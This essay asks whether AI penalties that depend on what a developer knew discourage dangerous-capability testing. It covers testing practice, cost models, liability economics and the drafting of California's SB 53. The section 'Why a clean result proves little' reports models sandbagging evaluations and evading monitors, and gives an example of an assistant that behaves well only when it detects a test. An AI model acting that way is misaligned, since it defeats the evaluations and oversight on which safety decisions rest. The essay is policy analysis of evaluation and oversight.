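# Do AI penalties tied to knowledge reward developers for not testing dangerous capabilities?

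## What knowledge-based penalties and dangerous-capability tests are

Some AI laws and bills set a higher fine that applies only to developers that knew they were breaking a rule or knew their model was dangerous. This is a knowledge-based penalty tier. Developers learn how dangerous a model is mainly from dangerous-capability tests, which check whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help build a biological weapon. A developer that never runs such a test may never have the knowledge the higher fine requires.

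Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models. Each model can guide a person with an undergraduate science degree through making and spreading a pathogen, and each lacks the safeguards the law requires. One company tested its model, saw what it could do, and released it anyway, while the other never tested for this ability. If the law allows a fine of up to $1 million for an ordinary violation and up to $10 million for a knowing one (the figures are invented), the company that tested would probably pay more, although both have put the public in the same danger.

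That result makes some sense, because the company that tested could have fixed its model and owed nothing, but it went ahead without doing so. However, a company that anticipates this may decide not to test, depending on how the costs of the test and the fix compare with the fines.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

The developer starts by choosing a threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its members test in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Developers work with specialists to write out how an attack might unfold and where an attacker would get stuck. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

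Developers design a test around a particular threat. If specialists think novices are held back mainly by a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, the developer can check whether the model helps a novice complete a laboratory protocol. A more expensive test simulates a large part of the attack and compares the success of novices who work with the model to that of novices who work without it. For a weaker model, the developer may only compare scores with those of an older model that it already considers safe. Cyber tests are based on the same kind of threat mapping, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

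The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. A model on public sale usually refuses to help with weapons, so testing that version would measure its refusals more than its ability. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for a version that almost never refuses, run at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software and tools around a model that let it carry out long tasks). Anthropic did much the same with its model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Its red teamers, people who probe a model for dangerous uses, generally worked with an earlier snapshot that lacked the usual safeguards. Specialists planned catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the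 model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0.

The developer then compares the results with a threshold it set in advance. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the upper one if it can replace the handful of experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the upper threshold. It wrote that certainty about the lower one is difficult, and that it treats the model as having crossed it as a precaution. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results of the automated tests. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower work, such as expert red-teaming. The comparison therefore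 depends on judgment, and someone inside the company decides when to stop investigating.

The last step is mitigation, which is a safeguard, restriction or delay that reduces the danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a case that included all of these steps. The threat was a model that could break into well-protected systems on its own. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that involves turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a further, expert-led test, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI decided that the model had reached "Critical", its highest level,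 delayed parts of its development and release, and strengthened its protections. Astra then refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities.

### Why a clean result proves little

Astra's result was positive, and positive results are easier to interpret than negative ones. If a model breaks out of a browser during a test, it has that capability. A negative result shows only that the testers did not get the model to do it with the tools they had. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use, since people keep finding better ways to draw out performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100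 researchers and officials discussed in draft, likewise concludes that the field's current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

Part of the problem is how much effort developers put into elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 50% on showing that its elicitation matches what attackers would try. The developer named sensible techniques, such as retraining the model and giving it tools, but gave no evidence that they were enough.

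A model can also make a test unreliable by "sandbagging", or underperforming when it is being evaluated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have seen models do this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could sandbag without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this is evidence that it can sandbag undetected, but not that it tends to.

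Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give a numerical example of how much this can matter. Suppose a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in a random 1% of tasks. A misaligned assistant would pass 1,000 tests in a row with probability 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so a clean run cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if the assistant can recognize tests, it can behave well in all 1,000 and write insecure code afterwards, so a clean run gives almost no evidence that it is aligned. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. The example concerns how a model behaves, but the calculation fails in the same way when a model hides a capability.

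This makes not testing a matter of degree under a law that depends on knowledge. A company that would rather not know can run a quick test on the public version of its model, see it refuse, and file the result. It learns about as little as a company that ran no test, but it has a document showing that it tested.

Outsiders can seldom correct a developer's account of its own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that much of what developers know about their training data, safety problems and internal evaluation results is undisclosed. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they sell. Anthropic brought in external testers for Mythos 5.1 but ran most of the evaluations itself. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review based only on the published evidence, agrees with Anthropic's finding on the upper weapons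 threshold but says it relied too heavily on the judgment of a few human experts. The law may not require an independent check either. *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a LessWrong post, describes American rules under which developers write their own protocols and run their own evaluations, with no independent audit. A regulator who has to prove what a company knew will therefore want its test reports and employees' messages about them, which won't exist if the company never ran the test.

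### From strict liability to intent

Lawyers sort violations by the violator's state of mind. Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that can help build a biological weapon unless the developer has blocked that use. The table shows versions of one unlawful release that differ only in what was going on inside the company.

| Mental state | What the enforcer must prove | The release in question |
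|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Only that the violation happened | The company tested carefully and found nothing, but the model has the capability after all |
| Negligence | A failure to take reasonable care | Nobody thought about biology, and the company skipped a test that a careful developer would have run |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustified risk | An early test looked worrying, and managers canceled the follow-up and released the model |
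| Knowledge | Awareness of the fact | Full tests showed that novices succeed with the model's help, and the company released it unblocked |
| Intent | The aim of bringing about the forbidden result | The company left the block out because a customer wanted help with a weapon |

A company that never tested could fall into different categories in this table, depending on what it suspected. If the danger never occurred to anyone there, the company was at most negligent. If its managers suspected the danger and chose not to check, they were probably reckless. Test results can be just as hard to classify. Anthropic's finding on the lower weapons threshold amounts to "possibly, so we assume yes". A company that reached such a finding and then released its model with no safeguards would be reckless, because it disregarded a risk it was aware of. Judges could disagree about whether it *knew* that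 the model was dangerous.

The penalty also depends on which kind of knowledge a statute requires. Actual knowledge is what a person was aware of, and an enforcer proves it with evidence such as a test report and an email discussing it. Constructive knowledge is what the law attributes to someone who would have known after reasonable care or inquiry, and statutes often express it as "knew or should have known". Under an actual-knowledge rule, the company that never tested stays on the lower tier, unless it was willfully blind. Courts treat willful blindness, which means believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it, as knowledge. Under a constructive-knowledge rule, the same company may land on the higher tier because a reasonable developer would have tested.

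Constructive knowledge is hard to apply here, although it seems like the obvious fix. A court has to decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run, and published frameworks and system cards help with that. It must then decide what the missing test would have found, when even careful tests miss things. An expert can test the model at the time of trial, but with better techniques than anyone had when the company released it.

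### Where knowledge enters a law

In the example of the two companies, both have broken the law, and knowledge affects only the size of the penalty, which is smaller for the company that didn't know. Legislators can base fines on other factors. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), bases the amount on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Its penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, doesn't mention mental state.

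Knowledge can also decide whether a developer is liable at all, so ignorance can remove a penalty as well as reduce it. Successive versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, treated ignorance differently. An early version exempted a model from most duties if its developer could reasonably exclude the possibility of certain hazardous capabilities. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, pointed out with some concern in a commentary that a developer that reached this conclusion reasonably and in good faith but got it wrong would not have violated the statute. Without the word "reasonably", the provision would have excused any sincere mistake, even by a company that had made no effort to find out. A later version, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* summarizes it, let the attorney general fine a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to critical harm. This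 is a negligence standard, which a company cannot meet just by not knowing about a hazard.

A reporting duty also depends on knowledge, since developers cannot report incidents they have not found. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* supports such duties because regulators may otherwise not know that a model is dangerous. SB 53 has a similar duty, with a 15-day deadline in the version that an analysis for the California Assembly describes. If such a deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, a developer that discovers no incidents cannot miss it. The European wording guards against this somewhat better, because a company can hardly keep track of incidents without looking for them.

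Whether a knowledge-based penalty discourages testing also depends on what the violator has to know. A higher fine for knowingly failing to publish a required document gives a company no reason to avoid a biology test, because the company can discover the failure by checking its own website. The incentive to avoid testing arises when the violator has to know about a capability of the model, which the company learns about by testing.

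### Why legislators grade by knowledge

The usual argument for punishing a company more heavily when it knew of the danger is a good one. A company that releases a model it knows to be dangerous has put its revenue ahead of other people's lives, and most people would think it unjust to treat a company that made an honest mistake the same way, even if the damage is identical. Criminal law separates murder from manslaughter on similar grounds.

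Another argument for tying penalties to knowledge is deterrence. A company that knows about a danger can weigh the fine when deciding whether to release the model or hold it back. If the company is unaware of the danger, it doesn't see that choice, so raising its fine tenfold may have little effect on the release. The larger fine would also fall on developers that tested carefully but missed something, which is likely to happen occasionally given the state of the science.

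Both arguments treat the company's ignorance as a given. But if a standard test would have revealed the capability, that ignorance was partly the company's choice, because it decided not to run the test. The company can be blamed for that decision, and a fine can influence it. A penalty scale based only on what the company knew at release doesn't account for the decision.

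## When skipping a test costs a developer less than running it

Whether a developer saves money by not testing depends on seven quantities. The table gives each a symbol and an invented value, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model has the dangerous capability | 0.2 |
| s | Chance that a test finds the capability if the model has it | 0.8 |
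| c | Cost of the test | $0.5m |
| M | Cost of mitigation | $1m |
| q | Chance that the authorities punish a violation | 0.5 |
| L | Penalty if the developer didn't know | $0.1m |
| H | Penalty if the developer knew | $10m |

Suppose the law forbids releasing a model with this capability unless the developer has mitigated it. Assume the test never gives a false alarm, mitigation removes the violation completely, and the developer cares only about its own expected costs.

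A developer that skips the test releases the model as it is. It pays a penalty only if the model has the capability and the authorities punish the violation. Even then, it pays the lower penalty because it didn't know about the capability. Its expected cost is pqL = 0.2 × 0.5 × $0.1 million = $0.01 million.

A developer that tests pays c whatever happens. With probability ps, the test finds the capability. The developer then does whichever is cheaper: it pays M for mitigation, or it releases the model anyway and faces an expected penalty of qH. With probability p(1 − s), the model has the capability but the test misses it, so the developer releases it unknowingly and faces qL. The total, where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts, is:

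c + ps × min(M, qH) + p(1 − s)qL

In the example, mitigation costs $1 million and the expected penalty for a knowing violation is $5 million, so a developer that finds the capability will mitigate. Testing costs $0.662 million in total ($0.5 million + $0.16 million + $0.002 million), 66 times the cost of skipping the test.

The next table compares this with two flat penalties, which are the same whether or not the developer knew.

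| Penalty | Cost of skipping | Cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1m without knowledge, $10m with it | $0.01m | $0.662m | Skip |
| $10m in every case | $1.0m | $0.86m | Test |
| $0.1m in every case | $0.01m | $0.51m | Skip |

### Why raising the higher penalty doesn't help

In the first row, raising H, the penalty for knowing violations, would not affect the developer's decision whether to test. If H went from $10 million to $1 billion, testing would still cost $0.662 million, because a developer that finds the capability pays for mitigation and never faces H.

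Subtracting one cost from the other shows this in general. Testing is cheaper only if:

ps × (qL − min(M, qH)) > c

The left side is what the developer can expect to save by finding the capability. Once qH is larger than M, which happens in the example when H passes $2 million, H no longer affects the condition, which becomes ps × (qL − M) > c. With the example's values, testing then costs less than skipping only if L is above $8.25 million. Below that, the penalty for ignorance is too low to make testing worthwhile, however severe the other penalty is.

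The gap between the two penalties can also discourage testing even when the test is free. Under a flat $0.1 million penalty, a developer would be indifferent to a free test, since the developer's expected cost is $0.01 million with or without it. With the knowledge-based tier, taking the free test raises that expected cost to $0.162 million, because a bad result would force the developer to spend $1 million or risk $10 million. The developer would therefore pay up to $0.152 million to avoid learning the result.

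L affects whether a developer tests, but the high penalty, H, does help once it has tested, by giving it a reason to fix what it finds. In the first row of the table, a developer that tests will fix the problems it finds, which cuts the chance of releasing a dangerous, unmitigated model from 20% to 4%. Under a flat $0.1 million penalty, it would release the model without fixing it because the expected fine is only $0.05 million, and the chance would stay at 20%.

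### Weak tests and missing records

In the example, a flat $10 million penalty makes testing only $0.14 million cheaper than skipping the test, and small changes in the other values reverse the result. The developer skips the test if it thinks the chance of the capability is below about 16%. It also skips the test if mitigation would cause a delay costing more than $5 million, because it would then release the model whatever the test found.

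The quality of the test matters too, because under the flat $10 million penalty, skipping is cheaper if s is below 0.625. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a formula for the chance that testers notice a model has crossed a danger threshold. The paper places dangers on a single scale of severity and assumes that tests have some sensitivity at each point on it. The chance of detection is 1 − exp(−R), where R is the combined sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. A model just past the threshold is hard to catch because only a narrow range of tests can reveal that it has crossed.

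Suppose tests are equally sensitive all along the scale and have an 80% chance of catching a particular model. For a model half as far past the threshold, the chance falls to about 55%, which is low enough that the developer in the example would skip the test. The financial case for testing is therefore weakest for models that have only just become dangerous. Bova and colleagues add that competition can keep AI companies from building good tests or acting on the results.

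So far q, the chance of punishment, has been the same whether or not the developer tested, but a developer with no test record may be harder to punish. Under the flat $10 million penalty, skipping the test costs $2 million times q, which is less than the $0.86 million cost of testing when q is below 0.43. If the missing record lowers q from 50% to 42%, the developer is better off not testing, even though the penalty is the same for knowing and unknowing violations. Removing the knowledge-based tier therefore doesn't guarantee that testing will cost less than skipping.

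### What economists found about learning of risks

Economists have studied the same choice in accident law, where a company that causes harm has to compensate the victims. Suppose the harm from releasing the unmitigated model is D. Society gains from the test if ps × (D − M) is greater than c, while the developer gains if ps × (qL − M) is greater than c. If the developer always pays for the whole harm, whether or not it knew about the danger, then qL equals D and the developer tests exactly when society gains from the test.

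This logic underlies a result in Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), a paper on liability and insurance, Shavell found that strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care. Negligence also creates the right incentive if courts expect companies to have investigated as much as they should. If courts look only at the precautions a company took, it may investigate too much or too little.

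Strict liability gives this result only if the company can pay for the damage, and a frontier AI developer might not be able to. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. A $10 million safety program leaves a 1% risk of that damage, and a $200 million program leaves a 0.1% risk. The total expected cost to society is about $2 billion with the cheap program and $400 million with the expensive one. But the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability its own expected cost is $60 million with the cheap program and $205 million with the expensive one. It therefore chooses the cheap one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because spending more on safety can improve the developer's chance of avoiding liability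 altogether.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that companies dislike risk and find that, under strict liability or negligence, a company may prefer not to know its own risk even when the information is free. A company that hasn't investigated can buy insurance priced for the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that it is a high risk and faces higher costs, and it has no insurance against that discovery. The same reasoning applies to fines for breaking a regulatory standard, but not to non-monetary penalties, which can't be insured.

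A company may also avoid testing because it would have to publish the result. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) examined testing and disclosure when testing is free, and Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, examined them when testing costs money. In their analysis, firms start with no special knowledge of how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. Buyers know the average risk but can't tell whether a silent firm is hiding a bad result or never tested.

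In an invented example, a firm that isn't liable for harm would earn $25 million if buyers knew its product was safe and $9 million if they knew it was dangerous. The product is equally likely to be either. If buyers assumed average risk, the firm would earn $16 million. When the law requires firms to disclose whatever they find, a firm that tests earns $17 million on average, so testing is worth $1 million to it before the cost of the test.

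When disclosure is voluntary, a firm with a bad result keeps quiet. Buyers grow suspicious of silent firms, which then earn perhaps $12.25 million whether or not they tested. A firm that tests and discloses a good result earns $25 million, so firms that test earn about $18.6 million on average. The information is now worth the difference, about $6.4 million, and more firms will pay for it.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure lets buyers see everything firms know, but voluntary disclosure leads more firms to test, and buyers hear more good news. The results are much the same under negligence, because firms take the required care and avoid liability. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because buyers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk. Firms still have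 a reason to test, because they can use the result to decide how much liability to build into their prices.

They also point out that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms investigate, because it could then require disclosure without discouraging tests. Real testing rules are much more limited. For example, American regulations require bicycle makers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one.

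Polinsky and Shavell's analysis applies only partly to dangerous AI capabilities. In their analysis, the people harmed are the buyers, who stop buying when they learn of the danger. A biological attack would mostly harm people who had never used the model, so its customers might keep using it after a bad test result. The developer would then lose fewer sales by disclosing the result, and its decision would depend more on fines, lawsuits and the cost of mitigation.

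### Why lawsuits can discourage investigation

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) examined the kinds of harmful output that companies look for in their own models, such as false accusations and help with crimes, and asked when a company would be liable for them. Some claims require proof of recklessness or a more culpable state of mind. Henderson et al. wrote that AI developers might avoid such claims "by not inquiring into what their model says or why".

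In defamation, for example, a company that knows its model keeps repeating a particular falsehood about someone, and does nothing, may be liable. Knowing only that models sometimes make things up may not be enough. Retraining the model to remove such falsehoods reduces the harm, but may also help prove that the company knew about them. In the cost comparison, L is zero for these claims, so no test that costs money can pay for itself by reducing liability. Henderson and colleagues thought that negligence claims would still give companies a reason to take care. They also thought that courts could weaken the incentive to stay ignorant by applying willful blindness more broadly, but noted that it was unsettled whether courts would do so.

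Ramakrishnan argues that the problem is a general one in tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. A company that investigates its product can cite the investigation to show that it took reasonable care. But the records of that investigation may help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the injury. They may also show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation.

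Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault, but Ramakrishnan argues that it wouldn't solve this problem because companies would still pay more if they knew about a danger. Evidence of that knowledge would expose them to punitive damages, and juries would probably award more for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish those awards, but he thinks compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

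The other reason is that strict liability still requires the plaintiff to show that the company's product caused the harm, though not that the company was careless. Evidence of causation is therefore more dangerous to the company than it would be under negligence. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numerical values that let anyone run the model on their own computers. If a criminal uses the published model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model was involved. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, they might have been able to prove it from the developer's logs. The riskier form of release therefore makes the developer harder to sue. Under negligence, a court could at least hold the decision to publish against the developer, but strict liability removes that risk.

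Here too, a developer can prefer to have no test record, even when the penalty doesn't depend on what it knew. Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability and negligence each make the incentive worse in a different respect, and that changing the liability rules probably won't be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and to give independent parties the power to check that they do.

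His argument is about incentives, and he doesn't show that any AI developer has canceled a test because of them. He relies partly on evidence from other industries, including Wendy Wagner's work on toxic chemicals. He expects the problem to be worse in AI, because regulators push makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products to test, and he sees no comparable system for AI. That last point fits the United States better than the European Union. He also doubts that developers act purely out of self-interest, though he sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

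### What developers gain from testing

Frontier developers run dangerous-capability tests, including expensive ones, so the cost comparison must leave something out. It omits, for one, that tests help companies improve their products. A test of whether a model can break into software also measures how well it can find flaws for the people defending that software. In the original example, testing would be the cheaper choice if it brought the developer any benefit worth more than $0.652 million, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

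The commercial benefit of testing varies with the test, however. A company that tests a model's coding or cyber skills learns a lot about a product it can sell. It probably learns less of commercial value from a long trial of whether novices can make a pathogen with the model's help. The commercial incentive may therefore be weakest for some of the tests that matter most to public safety.

Reputation is another reason to test. Ramakrishnan cites studies which found that lawsuits deter misconduct more by damaging a company's reputation than by making it pay. A lawsuit can also make public that a company skipped or rushed its tests. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, sued OpenAI in 2025. It alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and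 that the model had passed, which a developer with no tests could not have said. But reputation can also discourage testing, since a company that investigates a danger may attract scrutiny it would otherwise have avoided.

OpenAI's reply was also a defense of reasonable care, and Ramakrishnan points out that a company's lawyers could cite the need for such a defense when urging executives to test thoroughly. A company that skipped a standard test has a weaker defense. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, doubts that this gives companies enough incentive to test. A victim who proves that the developer should have tested more must also prove that more testing would have prevented the injury, which is hard with systems as opaque as AI models. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when a plaintiff would otherwise have little hope of meeting it. In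 *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 case, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

How much this defense encourages good testing depends on whether courts can tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Under the flat $10 million penalty, suppose the developer can also run a quick test that costs $0.05 million and has only a 10% chance of finding the capability. If a test record doesn't affect the chance of punishment, the total expected cost is $0.97 million with the quick test and $0.86 million with the thorough one, so the developer chooses the thorough test. If any test record lowers the chance of punishment from 50% to 40%, the total falls to $0.79 million with the quick test and $0.82 million with the thorough one, so the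 developer chooses the quick test.

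## Penalty tiers in California's SB 53 and other American state measures

The cost comparison assumed a law that forbids releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, contains no such ban. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and not mislead the public about risks. In the summer of 2025, legislators wrote a scale of fines that depended partly on what the violator knew, but they dropped it before the bill became law.

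### The scale in the July draft

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill passed the California Senate 37–0 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's legislative record, *CA SB53* (2025). The July 8 version left blank the amounts of two maximum fines, an ordinary one and one for "willful or reckless" violations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), called the penalty provisions vague and, with Wiener's agreement, replaced them with a scale based on both danger and knowledge.

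The lowest maximum, $10,000, applied to unknowing violations that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The committee's example was publishing a required report late. A developer that corrected its first such violation within 30 days of a warning would pay nothing. The maximum was $100,000 for a knowing violation that created no such risk, or an unknowing one that did. For a knowing violation that created such a risk, it was $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. The scale entered the bill. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the July 17 version, describes maximum fines ranging from $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the risk of harm and whether the violation was knowing.

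The invented penalties in the cost comparison, $0.1 million without knowledge and $10 million with it, happen to match the July draft's maximums for a repeat violator that created a danger. But the draft punished different conduct, namely failing to publish or carry out a safety plan, failing to report an incident, or making a misleading statement. A company can know it has done some of these things without knowing anything about its model.

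Suppose a developer's plan promises to test whether novices can make a pathogen with the model's help, and managers cancel the test to meet a release date. They know they have departed from the plan but not whether the model is dangerous. The top tier covered "a knowing violation that creates a material risk". If "knowing" describes only the violation, which is the more natural reading, the managers' ignorance about the model is no defense. If they also had to know about the risk, canceling the test keeps the company's maximum penalty at $100,000. Even on the first reading, the attorney general would have to prove that the violation created a material risk, without the evidence the test might have supplied.

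False statements were more of a problem, because replacing "willful or reckless" with "knowing" made it safer for developers not to check their claims. Suppose a developer announces that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and its managers suspect that this is wrong but haven't checked. They are probably reckless, so the July 8 wording would have put them on the higher tier. Under the committee's wording, they could argue that the violation was unknowing, and the attorney general would need to show actual knowledge or persuade a court that they were willfully blind.

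The committee also added a reporting duty that a test could trigger. Each developer would set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and would have to tell the attorney general within 15 days of discovering that a model had reached one for the first time. A developer that learned this from a test and didn't report it would be committing a knowing violation, but one that never tested would have no discovery to report.

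The July draft would have countered the incentive not to test by requiring developers, from 2030, to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they had substantially complied with their own plans. The auditors would have had access to internal records and would have reported any part of a plan too unclear to check. They could easily have found that a promised test was missing, but the draft didn't ask them to judge whether the developer had promised enough tests.

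### One maximum for every violation

Legislators narrowed the bill in early September to answer its opponents, according to a second *SB 53* (2025) analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They removed the audits, cut the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped the duty to report a first threshold crossing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), bases the fine on the severity of the violation and no longer separates knowing from unknowing violations.

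| Violation | Maximum in the July draft | Maximum in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000, after a chance to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing, no material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with a material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with a material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

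The cut from $10 million affected only companies that knowingly created a danger more than once. For a company that created a danger unknowingly, the maximum fine rose tenfold. In the cost comparison, whether a developer tests depends on the penalty for ignorance, so the final law is better than the draft on this point, even though its highest fine is much smaller.

Knowledge could still affect the size of the fine. The law doesn't define severity, and a court might well consider a deliberate violation more severe than an accidental one. But the court could also consider how much danger a company created or how important a skipped test was, and the law doesn't limit an unknowing violator to a small fine.

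Business groups disliked losing the lower tiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any fine. Their complaint is reasonable for a report that is a week late, but the July draft's $10,000 tier could have limited the fine for such mistakes based only on whether they created a danger.

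Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and only against a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

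The attorney general may not have many people to enforce the law. The state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff for the July version, at about $2 million a year. The final version gave much of the reporting work to the Office of Emergency Services, and the estimate for that version was that any enforcement staff might cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

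### Whether a large developer has to run any particular test

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, applying mitigations based on the results, and using third parties to assess risks. The law doesn't name any test, set a threshold, or specify how hard a developer has to try to draw out a model's abilities. *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, CalMatters' summary of the bill, reports a stronger requirement, that companies test whether their models could enable cybercrime or biological attacks.

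The Assembly committee's September analysis describes a requirement for developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which suggests that on some subjects a developer could acceptably answer that it does not. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, described the bill similarly in July, saying in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them.

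The law arguably requires at least some testing. It refers to "the results of assessments", which seems to presuppose that developers make them. The attorney general can also seek a fine if a developer fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with no thresholds, or no way of assessing them, arguably isn't one. But even if this argument is right, a developer would only have to assess capabilities somehow, and could do so with a cheap test.

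Two hypothetical companies have models that are equally able to help a novice make a pathogen. In its framework, Company A promises to run a trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't, and to delay release if the model helps the first group substantially. Company B promises in its framework to give the model a multiple-choice biology test and have an internal committee review the score.

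Company A breaks its framework and faces a fine of up to $1 million if it cancels its trial, or if it runs the trial, finds that the model is dangerous and releases it anyway. It therefore gains nothing by staying ignorant. The attorney general has to prove only that Company A failed to do what it had promised, not that the model was dangerous.

Company B gives its model the multiple-choice test. The score falls below the company's threshold, the committee approves the release, and the company publishes a truthful summary. Company B has complied with SB 53. If a criminal then used the model to kill 60 people, the company would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the attorney general could not fine it under SB 53 for testing so little. The victims' families could still sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place.

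Under SB 53, then, a developer avoids fines by promising little, and what it knows about its model hardly matters. Company A might therefore rewrite its framework, which the law allows as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. It could replace the trial with the multiple-choice test and say that the trial had become too slow for its release schedule. The law doesn't set a standard for judging the justification.

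The fine may be too small to make a company run even the tests it has promised. If the chance of punishment is 50%, as in the cost comparison, the expected fine for skipping a promised test is at most $0.5 million. A developer that thought only about fines would skip any promised test that cost more.

Publicity gives developers another reason not to weaken their frameworks. Customers, journalists and rival companies can compare Company B's framework with Company A's, and employees can complain if their company drops a test. When a large developer releases a model, it also has to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. If Company B's summary mentions only a multiple-choice test, outside specialists will see how little testing it did. For a company that worries about its reputation, these pressures are probably stronger than a $1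 million fine, but they have little effect on one that doesn't.

### Why California relied on developers' own plans

The year before, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, keep the results, and hire outside auditors. According to the July analysis, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offenses. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first fine could have been as much as $10 million.

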